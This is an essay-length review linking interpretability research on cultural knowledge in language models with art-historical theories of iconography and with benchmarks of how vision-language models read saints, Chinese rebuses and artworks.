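Of the four conditions for representing a connotation, these experiments best support two, being readable and being used. Probes recover the country at every layer, and switching units off or turning them up changes the output in the expected direction. Cultural specificity holds only in part, given the overlap between Mexico and Spain. But the tests mostly show knowledge of practices, because that is what the researchers asked about. A model can correctly answer a question about what people in Iran eat at work without representing that one dish is festive and another is served after funerals.

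Etiquette offers the best chance in this work to tell the two apart, and the results suggest that they are mixed. When Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons using NormAd instead of BLEnD, switching them off lowered scores on all the cultural tests. Switching off only the BLEnD neurons that were not in the NormAd set still lowered the etiquette and values scores. They conclude that the same neurons can hold both cultural knowledge and values. If so, connotation is unlikely to have its own neurons, and researchers would do better to look for it in directions that combine many neurons. Even then, a correct answer on NormAd may only reflect a memorised rule about what is rude in a country.

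Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests separability by changing what something connotes in one culture, inside a model, and checking that the model still identifies the thing correctly. The closest is the word-pushing experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues, which did not compare cultures and checked definitions only in preliminary tests.

Researchers could use an existing tool to begin testing whether a model's connotations can be changed separately from its references. Veselovsky and colleagues have a vector that shifts a model's answers towards Turkey. A researcher could add it while a model describes a hand with the thumb and forefinger in a ring, then ask the model whether the gesture would suit a message to a new colleague. If the description stayed the same and the advice changed from yes to no, the vector would have changed the connotation without changing the reference.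 If the model instead began to describe a Turkish hand holding a glass of tea, the vector would have changed something other than the connotation alone.

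## What art historians say about where symbolic meaning is found

Nobody can tell whether the "OK" gesture is friendly or offensive just by looking harder at a photograph of it. Art historians have the same difficulty with old pictures, and they can no longer ask the people who made or first saw them. They usually start with a method that Erwin Panofsky, a German art historian who moved to the United States, developed from the early 1930s. Much of the later debate is about what he left out.

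### Panofsky's three levels

Panofsky, in *Meaning in the Visual Arts* (1955), begins with an acquaintance who lifts his hat in the street. At the first level, anyone used to men and hats can see what he is doing (the *factual* meaning) and can often tell from the way he does it whether he is in a good mood (the *expressional* meaning). At the second level, recognising the gesture as a greeting requires knowledge of a custom. Panofsky traces the custom to medieval knights, who took off their helmets to show that they came in peace, and says an ancient Greek could not have been expected to understand it. At the third level, somebody who knows a lot about the man treats the gesture as one sign among many of his personality, class and period.

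The factual meaning is what the gesture refers to, and the greeting is a conventional symbol. Expressional meaning is the mood the man shows, which differs somewhat from affective meaning, or how people feel about lifting hats.

Panofsky applied the same levels to pictures. He thought that each level needs its own kind of knowledge, and that a particular kind of history corrects this knowledge when it misleads.

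| Level | In Leonardo's *Last Supper* | Knowledge needed | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is depicted | Thirteen men around a dinner table | Everyday experience of objects and events | History of style: how artists of a period depicted objects and events |
| Conventional subject (iconography) | The Last Supper | Stories and ideas, mostly from texts | History of types: which objects and events artists used for a subject |
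| Intrinsic meaning (iconology) | The outlook of Leonardo or of the Italian High Renaissance | "Synthetic intuition", like a doctor's skill at diagnosis | Comparison with the period's politics, poetry, religion and philosophy |

Panofsky says the *Last Supper* would only convey an excited dinner party to somebody who had never heard of the Gospels. That person could describe every face and dish correctly and would still have to read the Gospels to learn the subject. Panofsky adds that we are all in this position when a subject comes from outside the Bible and the best-known history and myths. Identifying the subject, the second level of meaning, also depends on the first, recognizing the objects. A male figure with a knife is Saint Bartholomew, but if the knife is actually a corkscrew, the figure is not Saint Bartholomew.

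Even the first level, which looks like plain description, relies on convention. In Rogier van der Weyden's painting of the Three Magi, a child hovers in the sky, and viewers rightly take him for a vision because nothing holds him up. In a German miniature from around the year 1000, the real city of Nain also hangs in empty space. Artists of that time used blank space as an abstract background, so the lack of support did not mark the city as a vision. Lorenz's *Ancient Mythological Images and their Interpretation* discusses Panofsky's earlier example of the ancient writer Lucian, who struggled with the perspective in a painting only a few centuries older than himself. Barthes came to suspect that denotation also relies on convention.

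The third level is the least secure. From about 1300, many artists stopped painting the Virgin lying in bed after the birth of Jesus and showed her kneeling before him instead. Panofsky connects the change with religious writers such as Saint Bridget, and sees in it a new emotional attitude in the later Middle Ages. A single text can confirm the link to these writers but not the new attitude. Panofsky admitted that the interpreter's own psychology affects such judgements, and that iconology might end up resembling astrology. His remedy was to compare the work with as many other documents of the period as possible, but the interpreter has to choose and interpret those too.

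### Judith or Salome?

Panofsky's best demonstration, which concerns the second level, uses a painting by the seventeenth-century Venetian Francesco Maffei. It shows a handsome young woman with a sword in one hand and, in the other, a large dish holding a man's severed head. Scholars had taken her for Salome with the head of John the Baptist.

Two women in the Bible nearly fit. Salome received John the Baptist's head on a platter, but she didn't cut it off, so the sword is out of place. Judith beheaded the enemy general Holofernes, but she put his head in a sack rather than on a platter.

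| | Sword | Charger |
|---|---|---|
| Salome in the Bible | No | Yes |
| Judith in the Bible | Yes | No, a sack |
| Undisputed pictures of Salome | None found | Yes |
| Undisputed pictures of Judith | Yes | Several |

Maffei's painting departs from the Bible whether he meant the woman to be Judith or Salome, so reading the text more closely can't identify her. Panofsky therefore asked which departure earlier painters had made. He looked for pictures in which other details identified the woman, such as Judith's maid or Salome's parents. He found several sixteenth-century paintings from Germany and northern Italy of Judith with a charger, but none of Salome with a sword. He concluded that Maffei's woman is Judith.

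He also explained why painters gave Salome's charger to Judith but didn't give Judith's sword to Salome. The sword was an honourable attribute, which Judith shared with martyrs and with virtues such as Justice, so painters would have thought it improper for Salome. In northern Europe and northern Italy, John's head on a dish had become a popular devotional image in its own right, separate from Salome's story, and people had come to associate severed heads with dishes.

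Panofsky's argument still depends on texts, because viewers can know only from the Book of Judith that a maid is a sign of Judith. One of his comparison pictures, in Berlin, had been catalogued as a Salome despite the maid, a sleeping soldier and a view of Jerusalem. His conclusion also rests partly on the absence of undisputed pictures of Salome with a sword. A few such pictures would leave the evidence evenly balanced between Judith and Salome again.

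But to identify the subject, even a viewer with perfect eyesight who knew the Bible by heart would need to know how painters had used swords and chargers. Painters connected the dish with Judith by repeatedly showing them together, and their public learned the connection, which nothing in the dish's shape suggests. The older pictures are only evidence of what Maffei meant, since he could have broken with them. In general, though, past use gives conventional symbols their meaning. If no community had ever treated keys as the sign of Saint Peter, giving an old man keys in a painting would not have identified him as Peter.

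### Why a dictionary of symbols fails

Even if past use fixes what a symbol can mean, a list of past uses doesn't show which meaning applies in a particular picture. Ernst Gombrich illustrates this in *Aims and Limits of Iconology* with the instructions that the sixteenth-century scholar Annibale Caro wrote for the painter Taddeo Zuccaro, who was decorating a study in the Farnese palace at Caprarola. To represent solitude, Caro asked for a phoenix because there is only ever one, a hare because it rests only when alone, and a pelican because King David compared himself to one when he was in hiding. Elsewhere the phoenix usually stands for immortality and the pelican for charity. Caro also asked for an elephant turning towards the moon as a symbol of solitude, but in the bedroom next door he used the same animal for night.

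Gombrich argues that nobody could work out what these animals mean here without the instructions. Even the painter and biographer Giorgio Vasari, a friend of Caro's who knew the theme, misdescribed a scene. Caro had asked for the misanthrope Timon throwing stones at people, but Vasari described people throwing stones at the hermits.

Interpreters often look symbols up in Cesare Ripa's *Iconologia* (1593), an alphabetical guide to personified ideas. Ripa's Solitude is a woman in white with a sparrow on her head, a hare under one arm and a book in her hand. A reader who looks up solitude will find the hare, but can't assume that any given hare means solitude, since hares can also stand for cowardice. Ripa himself warned that viewers can't understand most such figures without knowing the figures' names.

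Gombrich compares finding a meaning to finding a square on a map, which takes both a letter and a number. A symbol has a range of possible meanings, and the place or purpose of the work narrows them to one. Icarus falling into the sea suits a fountain in Messina because the story involves water. In the Bankruptcy Court of Amsterdam's town hall, Icarus is a warning against ambition. The setting, s in μ_con(I, a, s), therefore helps determine the meaning.

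This is why Gombrich wants interpreters to begin with institutions, by establishing whether a work is an altarpiece, a memorial or a garden ornament, and what people normally put on such things. He once had a gifted student who mistook Saint Catherine for Fortune, because both have a wheel as their emblem. The figure was on the wing of an altarpiece, so the student began to speculate about the role of fate in Christian salvation, and each ingenious step made the mistake harder to notice.

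Gombrich's account is weaker when a work outlives its institution. The winged archer at Piccadilly Circus in London is part of a memorial to the philanthropist Lord Shaftesbury, and the committee that commissioned it said it illustrated Christian charity. Londoners took it for Eros, the god of love, and celebrated when it returned in 1947 after being removed during the war. Gombrich follows the literary critic E. D. Hirsch in reserving "meaning" for what the makers intended and calling the popular view "significance". That rule is sensible for a historian of the 1890s, but a visitor who wants to know what the statue conveys to Londoners needs the popular view. If a symbol is whatever a community treats as standing for something, the statue became a symbol of love even though the committee did not intend it to be one.

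### Hidden symbols in Netherlandish painting

It is also hard to tell whether an object is a symbol at all. Panofsky argued that fifteenth-century Netherlandish painters practised "disguised symbolism", giving religious meaning to ordinary-looking parts of a room. Gombrich summarises an interpretation of the Friedsam *Annunciation* in which light falling through a church window is a metaphor for the Immaculate Conception, and the building's two architectural styles stand for the Old and New Testaments.

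Gombrich would have liked more evidence that anyone commissioned these symbols, though he accepts that religious painters did use objects in this way. The trees in the background of a Botticelli Madonna in Berlin are certainly symbols, because scrolls in the painting carry the biblical verses that compare a speaker to a cedar, a cypress and a palm, but a church window has no such text to show that it is a symbol.

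Meyer Schapiro's 1945 interpretation of the Mérode Altarpiece is harder to judge. While the angel visits Mary, Joseph is in his workshop with mousetraps, which Schapiro connected with a sermon in which Saint Augustine calls the cross a mousetrap for the devil. The match is striking, but Joseph was a carpenter and might well have made mousetraps anyway. A painter who disguises a symbol well leaves less evidence in the picture that it is a symbol.

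To decide whether a motif is symbolic, Panofsky proposed in *Early Netherlandish Painting* (1953) asking whether artists had an established tradition of using it symbolically, whether texts or ideas of the time support the interpretation, and whether the interpretation suits the particular painter. These tests are reasonable, but the second is easy to pass, because theologians had found symbolic meanings in so many things that a determined interpreter can nearly always find a supporting text. Gombrich usefully adds that such a symbol can only support the picture's main subject. The window in an Annunciation, for example, can signify something about Mary only because the Annunciation is the painting's subject.

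### What viewers had learned to see

Baxandall (1988), in *The Period Eye*, shifts attention from the makers to their public. He starts with a diagram from a book printed in Milan in 1481, a circle with angular projections on two sides. The caption identifies it as the shape of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. Readers interpret the same lines using the buildings they know. An Italian who knew about ground plans would probably have pictured a round domed building with halls on either side, while a Chinese reader of the same period, once he had learned how ground plans work, might have pictured a circular courtyard.

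Religious paintings relied on viewers in the same way. In Piero della Francesca's *Annunciation* at Arezzo, the angel and Mary stand on either side of a column. Baxandall repeats another critic's remark that if all knowledge of Christianity disappeared, people could suppose that both figures were worshipping the column.

Fifteenth-century Italians knew the story of the Annunciation in much more detail than most people do now, partly because preachers taught it to them repeatedly. The popular preacher Fra Roberto Caracciolo divided Mary's response to the angel into disquiet, reflection, inquiry, submission and, after the angel had left, merit. The first four match different types of Annunciation painting. Fra Angelico nearly always painted submission, while Botticelli tended to paint disquiet. Leonardo complained of a picture in which the angel seemed to be chasing Mary out of her room and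 she looked ready to throw herself out of the window. A viewer who hadn't been taught these stages might notice only that Mary seems upset.

Some viewers also supplied the figures' faces from memory. A prayer manual told girls to imagine the Passion in a city they knew, with people they knew in the roles. Baxandall suggests that painters such as Perugino painted generalized figures to avoid interfering with what viewers had already imagined. If he is right, part of what a painting conveyed to its first viewers came from their own imaginations.

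Baxandall has better evidence of what people were taught than of how it affected them, since a sermon records what the preacher taught but not whether the congregation listened. He also acknowledges that the way of seeing he describes belonged to merchants, professionals, courtiers and senior clergy. His account hardly covers peasants or the urban poor.

### Forms that change meaning as they travel

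Panofsky took much of his programme from Aby Warburg, a Hamburg scholar who traced images from ancient art into the Renaissance. Warburg was interested in what he called the *Pathosformel*, a visual formula for expressing strong emotion (Baroncini, Daquino and Tomasi, 2023, *Are domain-specific theoretical approaches valuable for the application of new computational methods?*). Such a formula can survive while its meaning reverses. Warburg's picture atlas, unfinished at his death in 1929, includes a Renaissance relief by Bertoldo di Giovanni in which a mourner beneath the cross has the wild movement of a maenad, an ecstatic follower of the wine god Dionysus. Warburg called this "energetic inversion". In Osgood's terms, the figure has kept its activity while its evaluation has gone from joy to grief.

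Panofsky describes two reliefs on the front of Saint Mark's in Venice that show how a carver could deliberately give an existing composition a new meaning. One is a third-century Roman work in which Hercules carries a wild boar to a frightened king. About a thousand years later, a Venetian carver copied the composition but turned it into an allegory of Christian salvation by replacing the hero's lion skin with drapery, the boar with a stag and the king with a dragon.

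The archaeologist Tonio Hölscher holds that Roman artists chose older image types because part of their familiar message suited the new work. *On the crossroads of disciplines* (Stoye, 2020) applies his account to early Buddhist art. The Venetian relief fits both views because it keeps the rescuer and the beast but changes the religion. But Panofsky notes that some Christian artists borrowed only the composition of their pagan models and none of the meaning. Viewers also did not necessarily recognise a borrowed pose, since a Florentine who had never seen a maenad would have seen only a woman in despair.

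### The swastika

The swastika is difficult for all of these accounts to explain because it has opposite meanings at the same time. Its name comes from a Sanskrit word for well-being. Hindus draw it on doorsteps and account books and display it at weddings, and it marks Buddhist temples on Japanese maps. In Europe and America, it was a fashionable good-luck sign in the early twentieth century, and the 1901 stone elephants at the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen still have swastikas on their sides. The Nazi Party adopted it in 1920, and within 25 years it had become the sign of a regime that murdered millions of people.

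A swastika's appearance gives some clues to its meaning. The Nazi swastika is usually black on a white disc and stands on one corner. Hindu swastikas are usually upright and often have dots between the arms. But many Hindu swastikas turn in the same direction as the Nazi one, and the Nazis used upright versions too. Somebody who memorised these rules would sort most swastikas correctly without learning why a Hindu one belongs at a wedding and a Nazi one is a threat.

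Panofsky's history of types does better because it places the Copenhagen elephants in the earlier European fashion, and a temple carving in a religious tradition much older than Nazism. But it can't settle cases where the traditions meet. Suppose a Hindu family in Berlin paints a swastika by its front door for Diwali, and a Jewish neighbour sees it and is alarmed. Nobody is mistaken about the family's tradition. Gombrich's approach adds the festival and the household, which make the intended meaning clear, and under his distinction the neighbour's alarm would count as "significance". The alarm is still real, and the family would probably want to know about it. Explaining the alarm requires something like Baxandall's viewer, who has learned from family history, school and films what that shape has meant in Germany.

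Warburg's idea of inversion, in which an image takes on the opposite meaning, explains why the swastika's change was shocking but doesn't fully describe the result. When a maenad's pose is reused for a mourner, a viewer who sees only the mourner no longer sees the maenad's joy. The swastika's older meaning survived, so the symbol gained a second meaning rather than simply reversing its first.

Institutions can also change the swastika's effect within a single country. German law bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of a dealer who had sold anti-Nazi badges and stickers, some of which showed a crossed-out swastika. Viewers understand the crossed-out swastika as a protest only because they recognise the Nazi symbol underneath.

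### When nobody knows the code

All these accounts presuppose that some group of people shared an understanding of the image. In *Iconology Revisited*, Kaya (2025) objects that Panofsky assumed such understandings were more widely shared and more stable than they were. Kaya's main example is a stone tray from the first century CE, about 12 centimetres across, which archaeologists found in a large house behind a Buddhist shrine at Taxila, in present-day Pakistan. The region, Gandhara, combined artistic traditions to an unusual degree. Stoye describes Greek, Roman, Iranian and Central Asian elements in a mainly Indian setting.

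The tray shows a figure riding a hippocamp, which has the front of a horse and the tail of a fish. On a Greek or Roman object the rider would probably be a Nereid, a sea nymph. But this rider's dress and pose don't match the usual type, and the rays around the head could belong to the Greek sun god Helios or the Indian sun god Surya. The tray has no inscription, and none of the companions or objects that would normally identify the rider. Scholars also disagree about what such trays were for. One proposes cosmetics and another ritual offerings, particularly at weddings. Kaya finds that the histories of style, types and cultural symbols don't settle these questions, and concludes that the tray has no single intrinsic meaning and was deliberately left open to interpretation.

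The first part of this is persuasive as a description of what scholars know, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Zuccaro's ceiling had a definite programme, yet it would look just as open if Caro's instructions had been lost. An image can resist interpretation because it never had one fixed meaning or because the evidence for that meaning is gone, and scholars can't tell which from the tray alone. Kaya suggests that an aristocrat might have seen Greek prestige in it and another owner ritual protection, but no ancient viewer left a record of either.

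Kaya's other example is the gravestone of a boy named Eupheros, from Athens in about 430 BCE. It shows him as a youth with a strigil, the scraper athletes used to clean their skin, although the grave held a child and his toys. He argues that citizens may have seen an ideal young Athenian while a slave saw a lost child. That is plausible, but it isn't a case of unstable codes, because all of them could have understood the strigil as a sign of athletics and still felt differently about the stone.

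Kaya, whose article appeared in a series of student research papers, concedes that Panofsky did not strictly believe in fixed essences. Kaya sensibly proposes a modest addition to Panofsky's steps, which is to trace how an object changed hands, who used it and how it affected them.

### Image, text, tradition, institution or viewer

Meaning is most plausibly found in the image itself when little convention is involved. Panofsky says that everybody can tell an angry face from a jovial one, and that landscapes and still lifes may have no conventional subject to decode. Baroncini and colleagues report Max Imdahl's criticism that Panofsky relied on texts and neglected the works' visual language. However, visual likeness is a poor guide to what symbols mean. In *Iconography as System*, Ibero (2023) compares a horse painted in a Spanish cave about 15,000 years ago with George Stubbs's painting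 of the racehorse *Whistlejacket*, from around 1762. The two are alike in subject and technique, but nobody would use one to explain what the other meant to its public.

Texts are most convincing as evidence of a picture's meaning when they fit it in detail. Gombrich points out that if a series of pictures matches a series of episodes in a book, the match is very unlikely to be chance. Often there is no such book. *Iconology and Semiotics* (Andersson, 2024) discusses a twelfth-century font in the Danish church of Sønder Broby, on which a man takes an axe to a stylised plant while a beast devours him. He may be an enemy of the Church being punished. One speaker at a conference instead connected the scene with the harsh medieval penalties for cutting down trees without permission. Asked whether a priest might have explained the carving in sermons, the speakers dismissed the idea because they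 knew of no proof. But the lack of surviving sermons is weak evidence that nobody preached them, and Fra Roberto's sermons show how much a preacher could add to an image.

Medieval art, like the Maffei case, supports looking for symbolic meaning in the tradition of images. Panofsky observes that artists in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries used ancient figures for Christian subjects but drew ancient stories in medieval dress. They might give Christ the pose of Hercules, for example, and show Aeneas and Dido as a fashionable couple playing chess. Panofsky's explanation is that artists passed on the poses by copying other works, while the stories came down separately through books. A convention can therefore pass from picture to picture without being recorded in any text.

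Institutions matter most when one tradition offers several meanings, as with Icarus. They can also show that a work has no symbolic meaning to find. The Florentine merchant Giovanni Rucellai had shrubs in his garden cut into the shapes of a pope, cardinals, Cicero, camels and harpies. Gombrich remarks that if the same figures appeared together in a chapel, scholars would look for a hidden doctrine. For conventional symbols, the evidence is strongest for a combination of the two answers, in which a tradition supplies the possible meanings and the institution narrows them down.

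The most disputed answer is that meaning is found in the viewer. Mieke Bal and Norman Bryson argued in 1991 that a work's meaning doesn't depend on its maker's intention and that each viewer may add a new reading. Andersson replies that any image will give each viewer some idea, whether or not anyone else shares it. A purely private idea, like the widower's about white, reveals little about a society. Baxandall's viewers are better evidence because the same preachers had taught them the same lessons. When a work has outlived its makers' purpose or reached people with a different history, as the swastika has, only its current viewers' responses can show what it now conveys to them.

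## How well models read cultural symbols in images

A vision-language model could learn pictorial symbols much as Maffei's public did, from many pictures in which swords, dishes and severed heads appear together. It may also have learned from the Book of Judith and a good deal of art history. Researchers have tested how well models read such symbols, with tasks ranging from naming the figure in a picture to explaining what the picture means, roughly following Panofsky's levels. Most of the tested models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the exact scores.

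### Naming the subject

Some models are good at recognising saints, at least in certain collections. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed ten models pictures of Christian saints and asked which of ten figures each one depicted. They used 1,864 pictures from ArtDL (a set of religious paintings), 863 from a test set for the cataloguing system Iconclass, and 718 from Wikidata. Two of the model families, CLIP and SigLIP, turn the picture and each saint's name into vectors and pick the closest name, rather than writing an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had only the names to choose from.

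| Model | ArtDL | Iconclass test set | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 83.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 75.3 | 45.8 |
| SigLIP (best on Wikidata) | 53.9 | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| CLIP (largest) | 30.6 | 40.0 | 56.8 |
| Small network trained on the same collection | 84.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Gemini and GPT-4o did much worse on Wikidata than on the other two collections. But CLIP and SigLIP did better on it, so the paintings themselves can't fully explain the difference.

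Spinaci and colleagues also found 36 pairs of near-duplicate images, mostly with one copy in ArtDL and one in Wikidata. They counted how often a model gave both copies the same answer, whether or not it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 12 of the 36, and GPT-4o for nine or ten, depending on the prompt. In one pair, Gemini correctly named Saint Jerome in the ArtDL copy but called him Saint Catherine in the Wikidata copy. With descriptions of the saints in the prompt, the largest CLIP model gave matching answers for 31 pairs but classified only 44% of ArtDL images correctly.

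Spinaci and colleagues suggest that differences in image size lowered the models' accuracy. They also think it likely that Gemini and GPT-4o were trained on the ArtDL and Iconclass images, which would mean that part of the 90% comes from memorization. The test may also have mishandled Wikidata's full-size images, since two strong model families fell to about the level of a small network trained on some 600 pictures. Whichever explanation is right, the 90% score is a poor guide to how well Gemini would do on an unfamiliar photograph of a painting.

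Even a perfect score would mostly be evidence about reference, because the answer only identifies the figure. A model may need to know that keys conventionally symbolise Saint Peter to name him, but it could also have recognised the particular painting or relied on his usual short white beard. One of the tests added Iconclass descriptions that list each saint's attributes, such as Mary Magdalene's book and crown, which might have helped show whether models use these symbols. The lists raised the best SigLIP model's score from 54% to 71% on ArtDL but lowered it from 59% to 53% on the Iconclass images. Gemini's scores hardly changed. It may have known the attributes already, or it may not have been using them. Painting out the keys and asking again would be a more direct test.

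Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène (2026), in *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations*, tested models on the broader task of labelling whole manuscript pages. Specialists had labelled the 9,735 pages with 2,333 different terms, about twelve to a page. Descriptive terms cover animals, objects, buildings and landscape, while interpretative terms cover identified figures, scenes and themes. Their best system of vision-language models pools suggestions from a small Qwen model trained on the labels and from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scores each suggestion on how clearly the page shows it and how likely a specialist would be to index it. Its F1 score was 0.500 for descriptive terms and 0.397 for interpretative ones.

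The gap is in the direction Panofsky would have expected, but the test had only 46 pages, so a few labels could account for much of it. The interpretative terms also include the names of biblical figures, which are again a matter of reference. Some of the errors have little to do with the Middle Ages. Specialists don't index hands, feet or ordinary clothes, so a model that lists them is marked wrong even when they are in the picture.

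One page shows robed doctors examining an undressed patient. The system correctly returned "medical scene", "medicine", "doctor" and "patient". Its candidates also included "anatomy" and "nudity", but these ranked just too low to keep. "Astronomy scene", which the specialists had also applied, was not among the candidates. Medieval doctors often consulted the stars, so the label makes sense to someone who knows what kind of book this is, but the doctors and patient alone don't suggest it.

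An image network that had never learned any language, trained on the specialists' labels, did better on the simplest measure, how often a system's first suggestion was right. It scored 70% of the pages correctly, compared with 53% for the combined system and 21% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Some of this accuracy came from learning which labels often appear together. For battle scenes, the network tended to propose sword, shield, bow and hauberk together, even if the page showed only one or two of them.

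### Pictures that work by sound

A Chinese pun rebus is a better test of symbols, because a viewer can name everything in it and still have no idea what it means. The things in the picture have names, the names sound like other words, and those words make a wish. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Lens of Chinese Culture*, give the example of a monkey on a horse. "On the horse" is *mǎ shàng*, which also means "right away". "Monkey" is *hóu*, which sounds like the word for a marquis. A viewer who knows the saying can complete it as *mǎ shàng fēng hóu*, "May you instantly become a marquis", which is a wish for promotion. The steps are

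image → sound → second sound → wish

Zhang and colleagues compare this rebus, in which a monkey and a horse stand for a promotion, to writing "I can see you" as an eye, a can, the sea and a ewe. A viewer who doesn't know Chinese sees only the animals. The rebus is an unusually clear case of conventional symbolism because the animals don't resemble what they stand for.

Many works combine puns with traditional symbols. On an eighteenth-century jar, narcissus flowers suggest immortals and nandina berries suggest heaven because of how their names sound, while lingzhi mushrooms traditionally stand for long life. The jar also shows a colourful rock that adds nothing to the wish, so the viewer has to know which objects to ignore.

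The researchers collected 1,011 works made over about two thousand years. For each work, models chose the kind of wish it expressed from seven options, such as long life, wealth or moral integrity. In a separate task, the models listed the elements that carried the meaning. For comparison, three native Chinese speakers without training in Chinese art each looked at 50 works.

| | Chose the right kind of wish | Share of key elements named |
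|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.3% | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.5% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 27.9% | 34% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 31% |
| Native speakers | 55.3% | 25% |

Gemini named more of the key elements than the native speakers did but chose the right wish only half as often. Better object recognition alone would therefore not have been enough to match the native speakers' accuracy. The element scores are rough because the researchers compared lists of English words, and about a fifth of Qwen's answers were in Chinese. The human score is also rough because it comes from only three people, and some of the older puns may mean little to Chinese viewers today.

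When the models got the wish wrong, they tended to interpret it as a wish for good fortune. Experts who read the explanations noticed that the models identified unclear round objects as peaches and tall ones as pines, both common symbols of luck and long life. GPT-4o interpreted only about 20% of the works about moral integrity or social harmony correctly. The five experts rated its explanations 3.5 out of 10 on average, although three of them were also authors of the paper.

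To test whether vision was limiting the models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the picture with the name of the story or saying it conveyed. Every model then chose the right option more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand the meaning but struggle to connect it with what the artwork shows. But the test doesn't show where the problem lies, because the name can give away the answer. "May you instantly become a marquis" already expresses the wish for promotion, so a model can answer correctly without recognizing the monkey or understanding the pun. A more useful control would have replaced the picture with the words "a monkey on a horse", to show whether a model had failed to recognize the monkey or to understand the pun.

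These results are now dated. A more recent paper, *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar skill by asking leading models to work out words and sayings from rows of emoji. The models did fairly well with common English expressions, where each emoji often stands for its own name. Chinese idioms were harder, because the answer can depend on a sound-alike word and on knowing the idiom. The models often recovered some of the characters but not the whole idiom. The comparison with the earlier results is limited, because emoji are much easier to recognise than a worn carving, and idioms aren't the same as auspicious wishes.

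### Explaining what a work means

For *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues had 15 models write critiques of 294 artworks from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. They expanded Panofsky's levels to five: what is visible, technique, cultural symbolism, history, and philosophy or aesthetics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5 on five scales.

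Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding declines from the first two levels to the last three. Their main evidence is that the models differ most from one another on depth and cultural alignment, the two scales meant for the higher levels. But larger differences between models don't show that the average score is lower. If half a class gets full marks in algebra and the other half fails, the class may still average higher in algebra than in spelling, where everyone is mediocre. The averages below come from the published scores of the 15 models.

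| Scale | Levels it covers | Average | Spread between models (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All five | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Factual accuracy | All five | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Cultural alignment | Symbolism and above | 3.4 | 0.48 |
| Depth | Symbolism and above | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Quality of writing | None | 4.1 | 0.24 |

Accuracy had the lowest average score. Twelve of the 15 models scored higher on depth than on accuracy, and the gap was widest among the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4.4 for depth and 3.6 for accuracy, and Qwen3-VL-235B got 4.4 and 3.3. No scale covers only visible content and technique, so the study has no baseline for measuring a decline. It does show that strong models write interpretations that the judge rates as deep but that contain mistakes. Such an interpretation may be worse for a museum visitor than a shallow description, because its mistakes are harder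 to catch.

Weaker models produced some critiques that didn't interpret the painting's meaning. A critique of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, by the Ming painter Shen Zhou, scored 2.45. It called the composition reasonable, the brushwork exquisite and the artistic conception profound, which could describe thousands of other paintings. A critique of an album by Wang Jian scored 4.80 for naming the brushstrokes he used on the rocks and tracing them to earlier landscape painting. But neither example is strong evidence of how well models read symbols from an image, because the prompt gave every model the title, the artist and the culture. Someone who had never seen Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* could write a respectable paragraph about it from those details alone.

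The experts also found interpretation hard to score. When two of them scored the same critique, their agreement was 0.54 on coverage and writing but only 0.35 on alignment, depth and accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, as it is among art historians, but it still limits how much one can conclude from a single score for "depth".

All the marks also depend on one AI judge, Claude. Yu and colleagues tried combining two judges but gave up because their marks disagreed so much. They then adjusted Claude's overall marks to fit human ones, which reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.446 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the 15 models being marked. It came fourth, and the researchers report that it didn't favour its own critiques.

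The models' critiques of Western works scored an average of 0.39 points higher than their critiques of Chinese works, and 13 of the 15 models showed this gap. The gap was about the same when the researchers compared only landscapes, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it. When they removed the culture label from the judge's instructions for 50 critiques by GPT-4o, the gap grew slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. This rules out bias triggered by the label, though the researchers take it to rule out any bias in the judge. A critique's content, such as a discussion of ink and literati painting, can still reveal that the work is Chinese, and a judge with less knowledge of Chinese painting might undervalue a good critique. The models' knowledge of Western art is probably better, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

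A simple alternative to a judge is to count how many of a tradition's key ideas a critique mentions. The agreement between this count and the judge's marks was close to zero (0.02), and Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that mentioning ideas and understanding them are nearly independent. But the agreement statistic penalises any difference in level, and the counts ran 0.85 points higher than the marks. The keyword count had an ordinary correlation of 0.53 with human marks, while the marks from Claude, the judge, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with human marks on a smaller set of critiques. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the judge's marks match human marks much better than the keyword count does.

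In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) asked three small open models eight questions about each of 38 artworks, mostly from the Western canon. They used no titles and read the answers themselves instead of using a judge. They first asked whether the work was a painting or a sculpture, then asked about its content, its emotion, how the artist expressed that emotion and whether any symbol helped express it. The paper gives no accuracy scores, and larger models would surely do better, but it is useful for showing how answers go wrong.

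The models described the contents of the works well and often identified the emotion, but their answers about symbols were the weakest. They nearly always said that a work contained a symbol, then named a facial expression, a dark palette or a bent tree. These express a mood, but no community has agreed that they stand for it, so the models labelled affective meaning as conventional symbolism.

Delacroix's painting of Medea shows why the difference matters. In the Greek myth, Medea murders her own children, and the painting shows her holding a dagger. One Qwen model described a serene mother with a playful child and didn't mention the dagger. Another noticed the blade, the cave and the tension but still concluded that the picture was about motherly love. Padó and Thomas suggest that safety training may have discouraged the model from discussing violence, but they saw the same problem in works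 without violence. A woman holding children usually means tenderness, and the model apparently lacked the story that would change that meaning here.

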